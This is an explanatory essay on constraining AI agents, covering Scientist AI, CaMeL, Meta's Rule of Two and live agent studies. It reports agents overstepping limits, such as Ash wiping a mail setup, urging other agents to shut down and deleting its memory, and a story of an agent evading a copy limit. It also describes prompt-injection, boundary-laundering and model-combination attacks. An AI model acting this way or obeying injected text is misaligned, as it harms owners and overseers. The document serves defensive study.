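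The small firm's office agent can't be this narrow. It has to read mail, compare a contract with an invoice and write shell commands. The firm would lose nothing if the model knew no virology, but it would gain little protection, because its worst risk is a deleted archive. Preventing that by leaving out knowledge would mean removing the programming skill the agent needs for its work.

Programming is much harder to remove than virology, partly because it appears throughout the training data, in manuals, forums, scientific papers and a vast amount of code. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and poorly for broad tendencies. Earlier studies that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to trick. Programming is a skill and not a tendency, but it isn't confined to a small share of documents either.

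The harmful and useful versions of a skill are also nearly the same. A command that deletes duplicate files will delete the archive if the path is wrong. To fix a flaw, a programmer has to understand how an attacker could exploit it. A developer could leave out collections of working attacks, but a model that programs well could reconstruct many of them. Leaving out programming altogether would eliminate coding agents, one of the main products developers sell.

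The same problem affects scientific subjects to a lesser degree. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, so removing one can damage the other. It proposes instead putting a marker before dangerous sentences during training and teaching the model which requests to refuse. This keeps the knowledge available for legitimate science, but the protection again depends on a limit the model has learned.

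Filtering can also remove things that people ought to know. *Position* (2026) warns that the alignment community is building tools that censors could use. A keyword filter can remove a historical event from the training data, and a more sophisticated filter can remove a viewpoint. Someone who filters a public dataset could influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. Publishing exactly what a filter removed would make this abuse easier to detect, but it would also show attackers which documents to look for. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents they had removed.

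### From oracles to services

Filtering training data might also affect what a model tends to do. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions proposals to remove stories about AI systems that turn against people, and information about how developers test models for deception. If filtering works better on facts than on tendencies, removing the information about tests is more promising than removing the stories. Neither would produce a model without goals, and researchers who want one have mostly looked to different designs.

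The oldest such design is the oracle, a system that only answers questions. Confining an oracle limits what it can do, but it might still have goals. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a related idea called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which calculates a route and displays it but does nothing to make the driver follow it.

The engineer Eric Drexler extended this idea to a whole economy in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that each deliver a bounded result with bounded time and resources. They wouldn't need a single agent with broad abilities and long-term goals, the form people often assumed such AI would take, though Drexler didn't claim that general agents were impossible. One service might translate documents,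 another might design chips, and others might develop new services. A translation service could be better than any human translator without trying to achieve anything beyond the translation.

The firm could divide its office work among services that each stop when their result is ready. One would read the sum on an invoice, another would compare it with the contract, and a third would fill in a payment form for the manager to sign. This works well for the cleaner's monthly bill but badly when a supplier sends a credit note for half of an earlier order. Someone then has to decide which service to use next and what to do if the results conflict, and the firm bought an agent to avoid making those decisions itself.

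AI has also developed differently from how Drexler described. The same general model can now translate, read contracts and write code, so a translation service may be a general model with a short instruction. The instruction specifies a bounded result, but the model's abilities are much broader. Software outside the model still has to enforce the limits on its time, tools and access.

### How Scientist AI would work

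Scientist AI is designed to keep goals out of the model itself. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio conceived it, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it. Bengio worries that current training gives models goals by accident. Models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then earn rewards for answers that get the right reaction. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents in the incidents of 2026 as coordinating toward goals that nobody had specified.

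The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues has two learned parts. The world model contains theories that could explain the data, each with a probability. The inference machine uses those theories to calculate the probability of an answer to any question. In principle, it averages over all the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose an invoice in the cleaning contractor's name shows a new account number, and the firm asks whether a payment to it would reach the contractor. The world model gives a 70% chance that the contractor has changed banks and a 30% chance that the invoice is a fraud. The payment would arrive 99% of the time under the first theory and 1% of the time under the second. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have answered 99%, and the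 firm would probably have paid.

The world model learns from observed data, but the inference machine can practice on examples that the world model generates, which reduces the need for real data. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't explicitly define how much of the world the model has to cover, and that this may include people's social and mental lives. To judge whether an email will cause harm, the system would need to know something about people.

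In July 2026 LawZero published a much more detailed version. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system that would work as follows:

1. It rewrites its sources to separate claims from facts. A blog post that says "AI should never be shut down" becomes the statement that a certain person wrote this on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as observed facts.
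2. It learns to explain these statements. For each claim, it has to estimate whether the claim is true, as well as consider other reasons why someone might have made it. The wish in the blog post is something to explain, so the system has no reason to adopt it.
3. It answers a question with a probability. It can do this in one quick step, or first propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and estimate the probability of each.
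4. A guardrail decides whether to release the answer. It asks the same predictor how much the release would raise the risk of a harm that the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The guardrail measures how much releasing an answer increases the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. If withholding an answer leaves a 0.1% chance of harm and releasing it raises that to 1%, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

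The most important rule is that training must never reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer, although the system may learn to predict what will happen. The system trains on a fixed dataset, and developers must choose between versions by how well they explain that dataset, not by how well they performed in use. Later events can enter only as ordinary records in the dataset for a future version. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Developers of ordinary chatbots break the rule whenever they reward the chatbot for answers that users liked.

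The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over several answers. This protection is partial, because the scaffold may include the history of earlier questions with the next one.

### Could goals appear anyway?

Training might produce a system that pursues goals even if nobody rewards it for doing so. A network that learns to predict well could contain a process that plans toward some other goal. The network could then give accurate answers except when a false one would serve that plan.

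Bengio and colleagues reply that such predictors are rare and that training has no reason to seek them out. They compare predictors that score equally well in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any score, before training favors some over others. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share by accident. They prove that

chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

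If one in a million predictors is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000. This bound has the same form as the one for a quantilizer and a similar weakness, because it depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small.

The paper's main reason is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan involves ten actions and succeeds only if the guardrail mistakenly approves all of them. If the guardrail makes such mistakes 5% of the time, independently, the chance of ten in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion. But if one gap in the data makes the guardrail overlook a whole type of fraud, it might approve all ten without any hidden goal. The paper treats whether the data contain enough information to recognize a danger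 as a separate question, which its theorems don't settle.

The argument also depends on training starting from an unstructured network, in which a complex, dangerous plan would be very unlikely. If LawZero or a partner started from an existing language model, the estimate of *R* would need a new justification, because that model would already have learned to imitate people with goals.

A predictor might also contain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. Scientist AI partly addresses this by requiring its reasoning to consist of statements that people can read and the predictor has to evaluate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs the network can't put into words could remain hidden.

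### Predictions that change events

An honest prediction can still influence the world. Suppose a system publishes a 5% chance that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. They stay calm, and 5% turns out to be about right. If the system had published 90%, they might have panicked and made that figure accurate. Both predictions would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone can't determine which to give. A system that prefers one outcome could choose the prediction that brings it about.

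The proposed solution is to make the choice outside the predictor. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system published each number, and the scaffold picks a number using written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the safer outcome. Someone still has to decide what counts as safer, but that decision is visible.

Consequence invariance should also keep the predictor from steering events on its own. In one of the paper's examples, a value moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the direction. A predictor that treats up and down as mirror images can't push the value toward +10 from both sides, because it would have to treat −10 the same way. It could still push the value toward zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues don't analyze how many real situations are symmetric enough for this protection to matter.

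### Turning an answering system into an agent

Even a predictor without goals can serve as the model in an agent. A scaffold needs only a few lines of code to do the following:

1. Ask which command a skilled clerk would most likely type next to finish the task.
2. Run that command and add the result to the description of the situation.
3. Ask again.

This is the office agent's loop, with a prediction replacing the request for a tool call. Developers turned language models into agents in much the same way, although pretraining only teaches them to predict text. An accurate prediction of what a goal-seeking clerk would do includes whatever the clerk would do to reach the goal. If a ruthless clerk would take a second bank credential, the predictor will return the command to take it.

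Bengio and colleagues conceded this possibility in 2025, and the newer design uses it. When the system needs to act, the scaffold supplies the goal in code that people can read, and the guardrail checks each proposed action. This is an improvement for an honest operator, who can see what the agent is trying to do. Leaving goals out of the model can protect people from goals that nobody chose, but a user can still choose a bad one, and someone with a copy of the model could write a scaffold without the guardrail. The 2026 paper's guarantee excludes deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the safety of agents built on the predictor.

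### Gwern's argument

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would build agents even if tools were safer, because agents have two advantages.

The first is economic. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. If the office system takes two seconds to prepare a payment and the manager takes ten minutes to get to it, nearly all the delay comes from the manager. A competitor that lets its system pay directly will be faster and need fewer staff.

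The second is that agents learn better because they can choose what to look at. Suppose a bug was introduced in one of 1,024 versions of a program. An agent that can run tests tries the middle version, rules out half the possibilities, and repeats this until it finds the right version after ten tests. A system that receives results for versions in random order would usually need hundreds. Gwern argued that the same advantage applies to choosing training data, deciding how long to think and using outside software, so agents would be better even at answering questions.

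Events since then mostly support the economic argument. Companies have connected their best models to tools and trained them to act, and customers pay for the result. The argument about learning is harder to assess because nobody has built a predictor and an agent of similar size to compare.

LawZero has answers to both objections. The scaffold can choose the next test by using the predictor to estimate which result would reduce its uncertainty most, so the system gets much of the benefit of experiments without a model that has goals. The scaffold then acts like an agent with a narrow, readable goal, and its actions need the same limits as any other agent's. LawZero also intends to sell Scientist AI first as a guard for other companies' agents, so it doesn't have to replace them in the market. But a guard must understand the consequences of an agent's actions well enough to judge them. If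 Gwern is right that agents learn better, the guard may become less capable than the agents it checks.

### What LawZero has built so far

By late 2026, LawZero had published a theory and raised a lot of money, but had not published a test of a working Scientist AI. The paper sets out what the rewriting of sources in step 1 has to achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the safety case rests on assumptions and that the team has proposed experiments to test them.

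The research listed on LawZero's website in late November included one experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed a sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could often answer perfectly. The experiment might help researchers find out whether a model can tell that it is in training, but it doesn't test the predictor or the guardrail.

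LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors. In July 2026 it had about 40 staff, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), and its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that attaches to existing models. That month Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany.

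The first working products are due in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The most useful early test would compare the guardrail with an ordinary language model of the same size doing the same job, because companies already use such models to monitor agents. The error rates of Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code are a rough standard to beat.

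## Do limits on the parts hold for the whole?

Developers can test an agent's parts one at a time, checking that the model refuses dangerous requests, that the sandbox holds and that each credential covers only one job. Even if every part passes, the assembled agent may do something that no part could do alone. The office agent's mail tool can't move money and its bank credential can't read mail, but together they allow a stranger's email to trigger a payment.

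### Ability comes from the combination

An early experiment measured how much the components around a model can add to its abilities. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent running GPT-4 on 15 security flaws in isolated test websites. It exploited 11 of them (73%) at least once in five attempts. With the same tools but without its reference documents and detailed instructions, it exploited only two (13%). The researchers didn't remove the tools, because the agent could not have used a website without them.

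GPT-4 is now obsolete, and a current model would probably depend less on a handful of documents. But the result still matters for testing, because a developer who finds a model harmless in a plain scaffold has learned little about how the same model would behave with better instructions, a reference library or a search tool that supplies information missing from its training.

The parts can also belong to different companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied a user with access to two models. One is highly capable but refuses harmful requests, and the other is less capable but rarely refuses. The user splits a harmful task in two, giving the first model the part that is difficult but harmless by itself and the second model the part that is easy but harmful.

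In one test, models had to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting the task and giving both halves to the same model helped very little, so the gain came from combining different models. The gain was smaller for some other pairs. Mistral 7B succeeded about 24% of the time alone and about 50% with Opus. Another language model graded the programs, which makes the exact figures less certain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

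Better refusals would not have prevented this, because the stronger model never did anything its developer would want it to refuse. A developer also can't rule out the risk with one test before release, since another company may later publish a model that supplies the missing capability. Limits on the finished product, such as DNA screening, are more robust here because they apply however many models were used.

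### Three kinds of access that allow a leak

Access combines in a similar way, and the dangerous combination is easier to identify. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The office agent has all three. If the firm removes any one of them, a hidden instruction in an email can no longer cause a leak:

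| What the firm removes | What the agent can still do | Why the attack fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client records and other private data | Read strangers' mail and answer it | The agent has nothing private to send |
| All text from outsiders | Read client records and write to clients | The attacker can't reach the agent |
| Every way to send information out | Read both strangers' mail and client records | The stolen data stays inside |

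The last option is harder than it looks, because an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address or giving its user a link to click. The address itself can contain the data.

Willison lists more than a dozen products with leaks of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data got out. But a user who connects tools from several suppliers can recreate the combination, and no single supplier can then fix it. One tool can also have all three properties. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public comments, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish changes.

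Many companies sell filters that detect malicious instructions, but Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by web security standards. Models have become much harder to fool, but attackers still succeed more often when they can keep trying. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, prompt injection worked against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

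Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a design rule based partly on Willison's idea. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside

The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers false payments and deleted files. An agent that needs all three should not work without human approval or another reliable check. The agent may change which properties it has during a session if this blocks the attacker's path. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

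### The rule applied to the office agent

Paying the cleaner's invoice requires all three properties. The agent has to read mail from outside, use the firm's bank account and send money. The firm could comply with the rule in three ways:

- It could let the agent read mail only from known senders. This would stop strangers, but not a criminal who has taken over the contractor's mailbox, or a contractor who unknowingly forwards a malicious document.
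- It could take away the bank credential and the private files. The agent would then be safe to leave alone but unable to pay anyone.
- It could let the agent prepare payments for the manager to approve. This keeps most of the benefit, but it relies on the manager's attention.

The third option is the most practical for a small firm, especially if the manager has to approve only payments that don't match the firm's own records. An automatic check against those records would arguably count as the reliable validation Meta requires, because an email can't change the records.

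The firm might instead have one session read the invoice and another pay it. This achieves little if the first session passes the invoice's text to the second. Even if it passes only a sum and an account number, the account may belong to an attacker. The memory file also connects the sessions, so the firm would have to treat it as untrusted input whenever outside text could have reached it.

The rule addresses only the most serious effects of prompt injection. Meta lists agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve. For example, the rule allows an agent that never reads outside text to have access to both the archive and the delete command, and that agent can still delete the archive by mistake.

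### Separating the plan from the mail

The Rule of Two treats an agent as a single unit, which is reasonable because in most agents everything the model reads ends up in the same place. The four agents that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined all put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates them. It develops an earlier idea of Willison's, in which one model has the tools and another reads the dangerous text. With the office agent, it would work like this:

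1. A planning model sees the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program that finds the March invoice, extracts the sum and the account number, looks up the fee in the contract, and pays if the sums match.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts the sum and the account number. If the invoice also says to forward the client list, nothing happens, because the reading model can't send mail and the program contains no such step.
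4. The interpreter records that both values came from outside mail. This label follows them into anything the program calculates from them.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the firm's policies. One policy might forbid payments to an account number that came from an email.

Outside text therefore can't add a step to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. It is an enforced limit because it holds even if the reading model treats everything in the malicious invoice as true.

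The text can still determine which of the planned branches the program follows, so a forged invoice for exactly $840 leads to the payment step. A false account number also gets through step 3, because it is a value and not an instruction, and only the policy in step 5 stops it. In this example, a firm that installed CaMeL without writing any policies would be safe from the theft of its client list but could still pay the wrong person.

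### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems of several agents. They took the tasks from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, and divided the tools in each set among two to four specialized agents. A coordinating agent receives the user's request and assigns the work. The researchers ran 949 attacks against each of five models, and configured no policies, so the results show the effect of separating the plan from the data:

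| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a defense | With CaMeL on each agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL made a large difference for the two models that were easy to fool, but the others had few successful attacks for it to prevent. Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. GPT-5.5 completed 87% and no attack on it succeeded, but that doesn't make it immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that in a large competition, attackers who could adapt succeeded against every leading model tested. Results without a defense also vary a lot between models and tests. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attacks on AgentDojo tasks succeeded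 50.4% of the time against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to write plans that cover more of what could happen, so the loss may continue to shrink. CaMeL is also significantly slower than simpler defenses that rely on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

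Most of the failures occurred because the planning model must commit to a plan before it sees any data, and the need for another step may become clear only from the data. If the contractor writes in an email that the invoice is on a website, an ordinary agent can open the site, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already allows for it. Developers also have to describe in advance exactly what each tool returns, because the program must handle output that the planning model hasn't seen.

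When an agent in the AssetOpsBench tests couldn't find records for the requested dates or machine, it sometimes returned records for similar ones, and the coordinating agent's program used them without detecting the substitution. The office equivalent would be asking for the March invoice, receiving February's and paying it again. No attacker is involved, and each agent does something fairly sensible.

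### When one agent instructs another

About nine of the 4,745 attacks in these tests got past CaMeL, and all of them exploited the same gap between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this gap with three agents that each run CaMeL. One coordinates the work, one reads a database and one sends notifications. A user asks them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. Someone has hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

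The database agent and the coordinating agent both treat the text from the database as data, so their plans don't change. The coordinating agent then instructs the notification agent to send Julie the summary, and pastes in the summary with the hidden instruction. The notification agent treats everything from its user as trusted, and its user is the coordinating agent. Its planning model therefore treats the hidden instruction as part of the request and adds the email to its plan. The applicants' details leak even though every agent has followed its own rules.

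The researchers call this boundary laundering and prove that the problem is general. If an agent can both read untrusted text and instruct another agent, some legitimate request will make it include what it has read in an instruction, so the text can change the second agent's plan. An agent that can't instruct others can still report the text to the agent above it, which may include it in its next instruction. Any system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted text therefore lacks the guarantee that its individual agents have, provided the agents are flexible enough to handle such requests. The proof shows that a vulnerable request exists but doesn't show that such requests are common. Protecting each agent separately still blocks attacks that have to change the plan of the agent that first reads the text.

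The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. An instruction such as "send the attached summary to the recipient" goes to the other agent's planning model. The summary goes into a variable that the planning model can't read. The interpreter refuses any instruction whose wording depends on a tool's output, and values keep their labels when they pass between agents. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded. The change reduced the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

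The guarantee covers only systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent. It doesn't yet cover agents that communicate as equals or share a memory. The current interpreter can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets a variable to "urgent" if an email contains a certain word and to "normal" otherwise. The interpreter may label the result as trusted because the planning model wrote both words, even though the email's sender determined which one the program used.

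Agents without CaMeL can make the same mistake more easily. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted material and returning only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's report more than the original material, an attacker who fools the sub-agent has a better chance of misleading the main agent. The office agent might ignore an email saying "the bank details have changed" but act on a colleague agent's note that says the same thing.

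Shared services can connect agents that nobody meant to connect. After the exercise in which a prompt tricked Claude into sending out an employee's credentials, Anthropic staff posted the prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker to the thread that would let them notice if an agent picked up the text.

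### Two weeks with six agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed such combinations in live agents in early 2026 (*Agents of Chaos*). They set up six agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and gave each its own virtual machine, storage and lasting memory. The agents had email, a shell and Discord accounts, and could edit their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

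In one case, a missing tool made an agent more destructive. A researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, but it had a shell. With the researcher's approval, it reset the whole local mail setup, which the owner then had to reinstall. The email was still on the mail company's server. Giving Ash a tool to delete single messages would have been much safer than leaving it to rely on a shell that could do almost anything.

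Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link in its memory to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher added invented holidays on which agents had to behave in certain ways, and on one of them Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and sent the link to another agent unprompted. The attack lasted because the link was in Ash's memory, the researcher could change it at any time by editing the document, and Ash's rights on the server let it carry out the instructions against other people.

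A safeguard that worked in one channel failed in another. When a researcher changed their display name to the owner's in an existing channel, the agent Ash noticed that the account number behind the name was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as the owner. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings.

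The agents sometimes made each other safer. When two agents received the same suspicious request, one refused and the other complied. They compared notes, and the second adopted the first one's caution. In a different test, an agent refused to spread malicious instructions to other agents, whether the researcher hid them in code, an image or a fake system message. But agents can pass on bad practices the same way as good ones, as the constitution shows.

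Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures and did not estimate how often they happen. They also gave the agents far more freedom than most companies would and ran them on software that was still unreliable. The study is good evidence that these combinations can fail in realistic conditions, but it provides little evidence about how likely a carefully restricted agent is to fail in the same way.

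A short story from 2023, which its writers say isn't a prediction, imagines a far worse outcome. A group of developers builds an agent that can improve its own scaffold, and includes a routine to stop it from running copies of itself. The agent behaves well in a closed test. But when the developers connect it to a network of other agents and tools, it treats the routine as a fault and uses an outside language model to help find a way around it. Its copies spread to other servers and eventually disrupt the world economy.

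The later events depend on many doubtful assumptions, but the developers' first two mistakes are ordinary. They tested the agent in isolation and assumed the result would still apply once it had new tools and partners. They also wrote the copying limit into code that the agent could modify or bypass. The agent could not have modified or bypassed a quota imposed by the company that runs the servers, at least until it found other servers.

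### Safeguards that fail together

A common response to imperfect safeguards is to use several. If three safeguards each miss 10% of failures, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But independence is a strong assumption. If 5% of failures defeat all three, the combined system misses about 50 times as many.

Let *β* be the share of failures that defeat every safeguard and *q* the chance that a single safeguard misses one of the others. With *n* safeguards,

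share missed = *β* + (1 − *β*)*q*ⁿ

If each safeguard still misses 10% overall and *β* is 5%, *q* is about 5.3%. Adding safeguards then has very different effects:

| Number of safeguards | Missed if they are independent | Missed if 5% of failures defeat them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

If the safeguards share a weakness, the second one halves the number of misses, and the third and fourth add almost nothing. The firm would gain much more from reducing the 5%.

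Suppose the firm relies on the office agent to notice a fraudulent invoice, a second model to review the payment, and the manager to approve it. All three judge the payment by reading the same invoice, so a good forgery sent from the contractor's real mailbox could deceive them all. Calling the contractor at a number already on file would add more protection than another reader, because someone who controls the mailbox may not control the phone.

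In the live study, for example, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly refused to believe this, and one described their agreement as "good redundancy". But they had checked the claim by messaging the Discord account to ask whether it was genuine. If an impostor had controlled it, both agents would have received the same false answer. Shapira and colleagues note that the agreement only reinforced the agents' shared mistake.

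Attackers make a shared weakness more dangerous because they don't choose their methods at random. Perhaps only 5% of accidental failures would defeat every safeguard. But an attacker who discovers what those failures have in common can exploit it every time, so the system may stop almost none of their attacks.

Because every safeguard in the table misses 10% in both columns, testing each one separately can't reveal the problem, but testing them together can do so in a few trials. If 5% of failures get past all three safeguards, a test with 100 realistic failures will almost certainly include at least one that does. But the test has to include the kinds of failure that all the safeguards might miss. If the firm tests only a hundred clumsy forgeries from unknown addresses, it won't learn what happens when a perfect one comes from the contractor's own mailbox.

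## Will developers and users keep the limits in place?

People can change almost every limit described so far. The small firm's manager can raise the office agent's payment cap in a minute, the agent's developer can loosen a default setting in the next update, and both have reasons to do so.

### Why limits loosen

When an agent lacks a permission it needs, it stops halfway through a task, someone finishes the work by hand, and the manager hears about it the same day. An unnecessary permission may go unnoticed for years, until something goes wrong.

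Suppose the manager spends five minutes a day approving payments. Over 240 working days that is 20 hours, which costs $1,000 at $50 an hour. If dropping the approvals adds a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing $40,000, the expected loss is only $80, so dropping them seems worthwhile. It still does if the true chance is 1 in 50, which makes the expected loss $800. The firm would also be slow to learn the true chance from experience, because even at 1 in 50 it would get through 98% of years without a loss.

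Each decision to grant an agent another permission may be sensible by itself, but an agent can use permissions in combination. Adding a tenth permission creates nine new pairs, and a manager who checks only whether the new permission is safe by itself doesn't examine any of those pairs.

Developers make the same calculation for their own work. Anthropic reports that its developers are more productive when Claude has access that the company would have refused it a year earlier. It argues that as agents take over the work of a person or a team, the benefit lost by not using them grows until it outweighs the risk, as long as engineers can cap the damage. But in April 2026 the company held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model could do too much damage. It expects similar models to be released more widely once defenders have secured critical systems.

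The developer also doesn't bear all the damage its agents cause. The organizations that agents broke into during the 2026 tests had to deal with the intrusions themselves. A developer that counts only its own losses will choose looser limits than others at risk would want.

### How much freedom users give their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asks for approval by default, but users can switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop.

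Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from checking each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and this kind of supervision suits mistakes that develop slowly, but it doesn't help when one command deletes an archive. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, but these figures don't show how often a user stopped something harmful.

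The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect which users kept using the agent. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

The 99.9th percentile for how long an agent worked unattended in one turn rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, then declined somewhat. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, users may keep loosening limits even if models stop improving.

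For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic had Claude classify about a million individual tool calls:

| What Claude looked for | Share of tool calls |
| --- | --- |
| At least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| Some human involvement | 73% |
| An action that nobody could undo | 0.8% |

Most of this is reassuring, although 0.8% of a million calls is still 8,000 irreversible actions. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. These figures are rough because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, customers may have safeguards that Anthropic can't see, and many of the riskiest calls were probably tests.

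An agent can also hold itself back by stopping to ask the user questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This behavior is learned, so a new model version could weaken it without any user changing a setting.

### What developers disclose

A firm choosing an agent has to rely mostly on what the developer publishes about the agent's limits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. Of these, 12 were chat products with tools, 5 were agents that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 were platforms on which companies build agents for office work. The researchers read public documents, tried some demos and wrote to the developers, but didn't test the agents' behavior.

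| Feature | Agents with public documentation, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Built-in limits on tools and their permissions | 8 |
| Defenses against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Tests by an outside organization | 3 |

The Index has eight safety fields for each agent, and 135 of the 240 fields across all agents were blank. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one. There was no documented way to stop four agents that can work on their own (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some office platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once, so a firm that wanted to halt a misbehaving invoice agent would also have to halt the one answering customers.

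A blank field doesn't prove that a limit is missing. A company may isolate its agents without saying so, and developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. The data is also nearly a year old. But a company can remove a limit without outsiders noticing if they never knew it existed.

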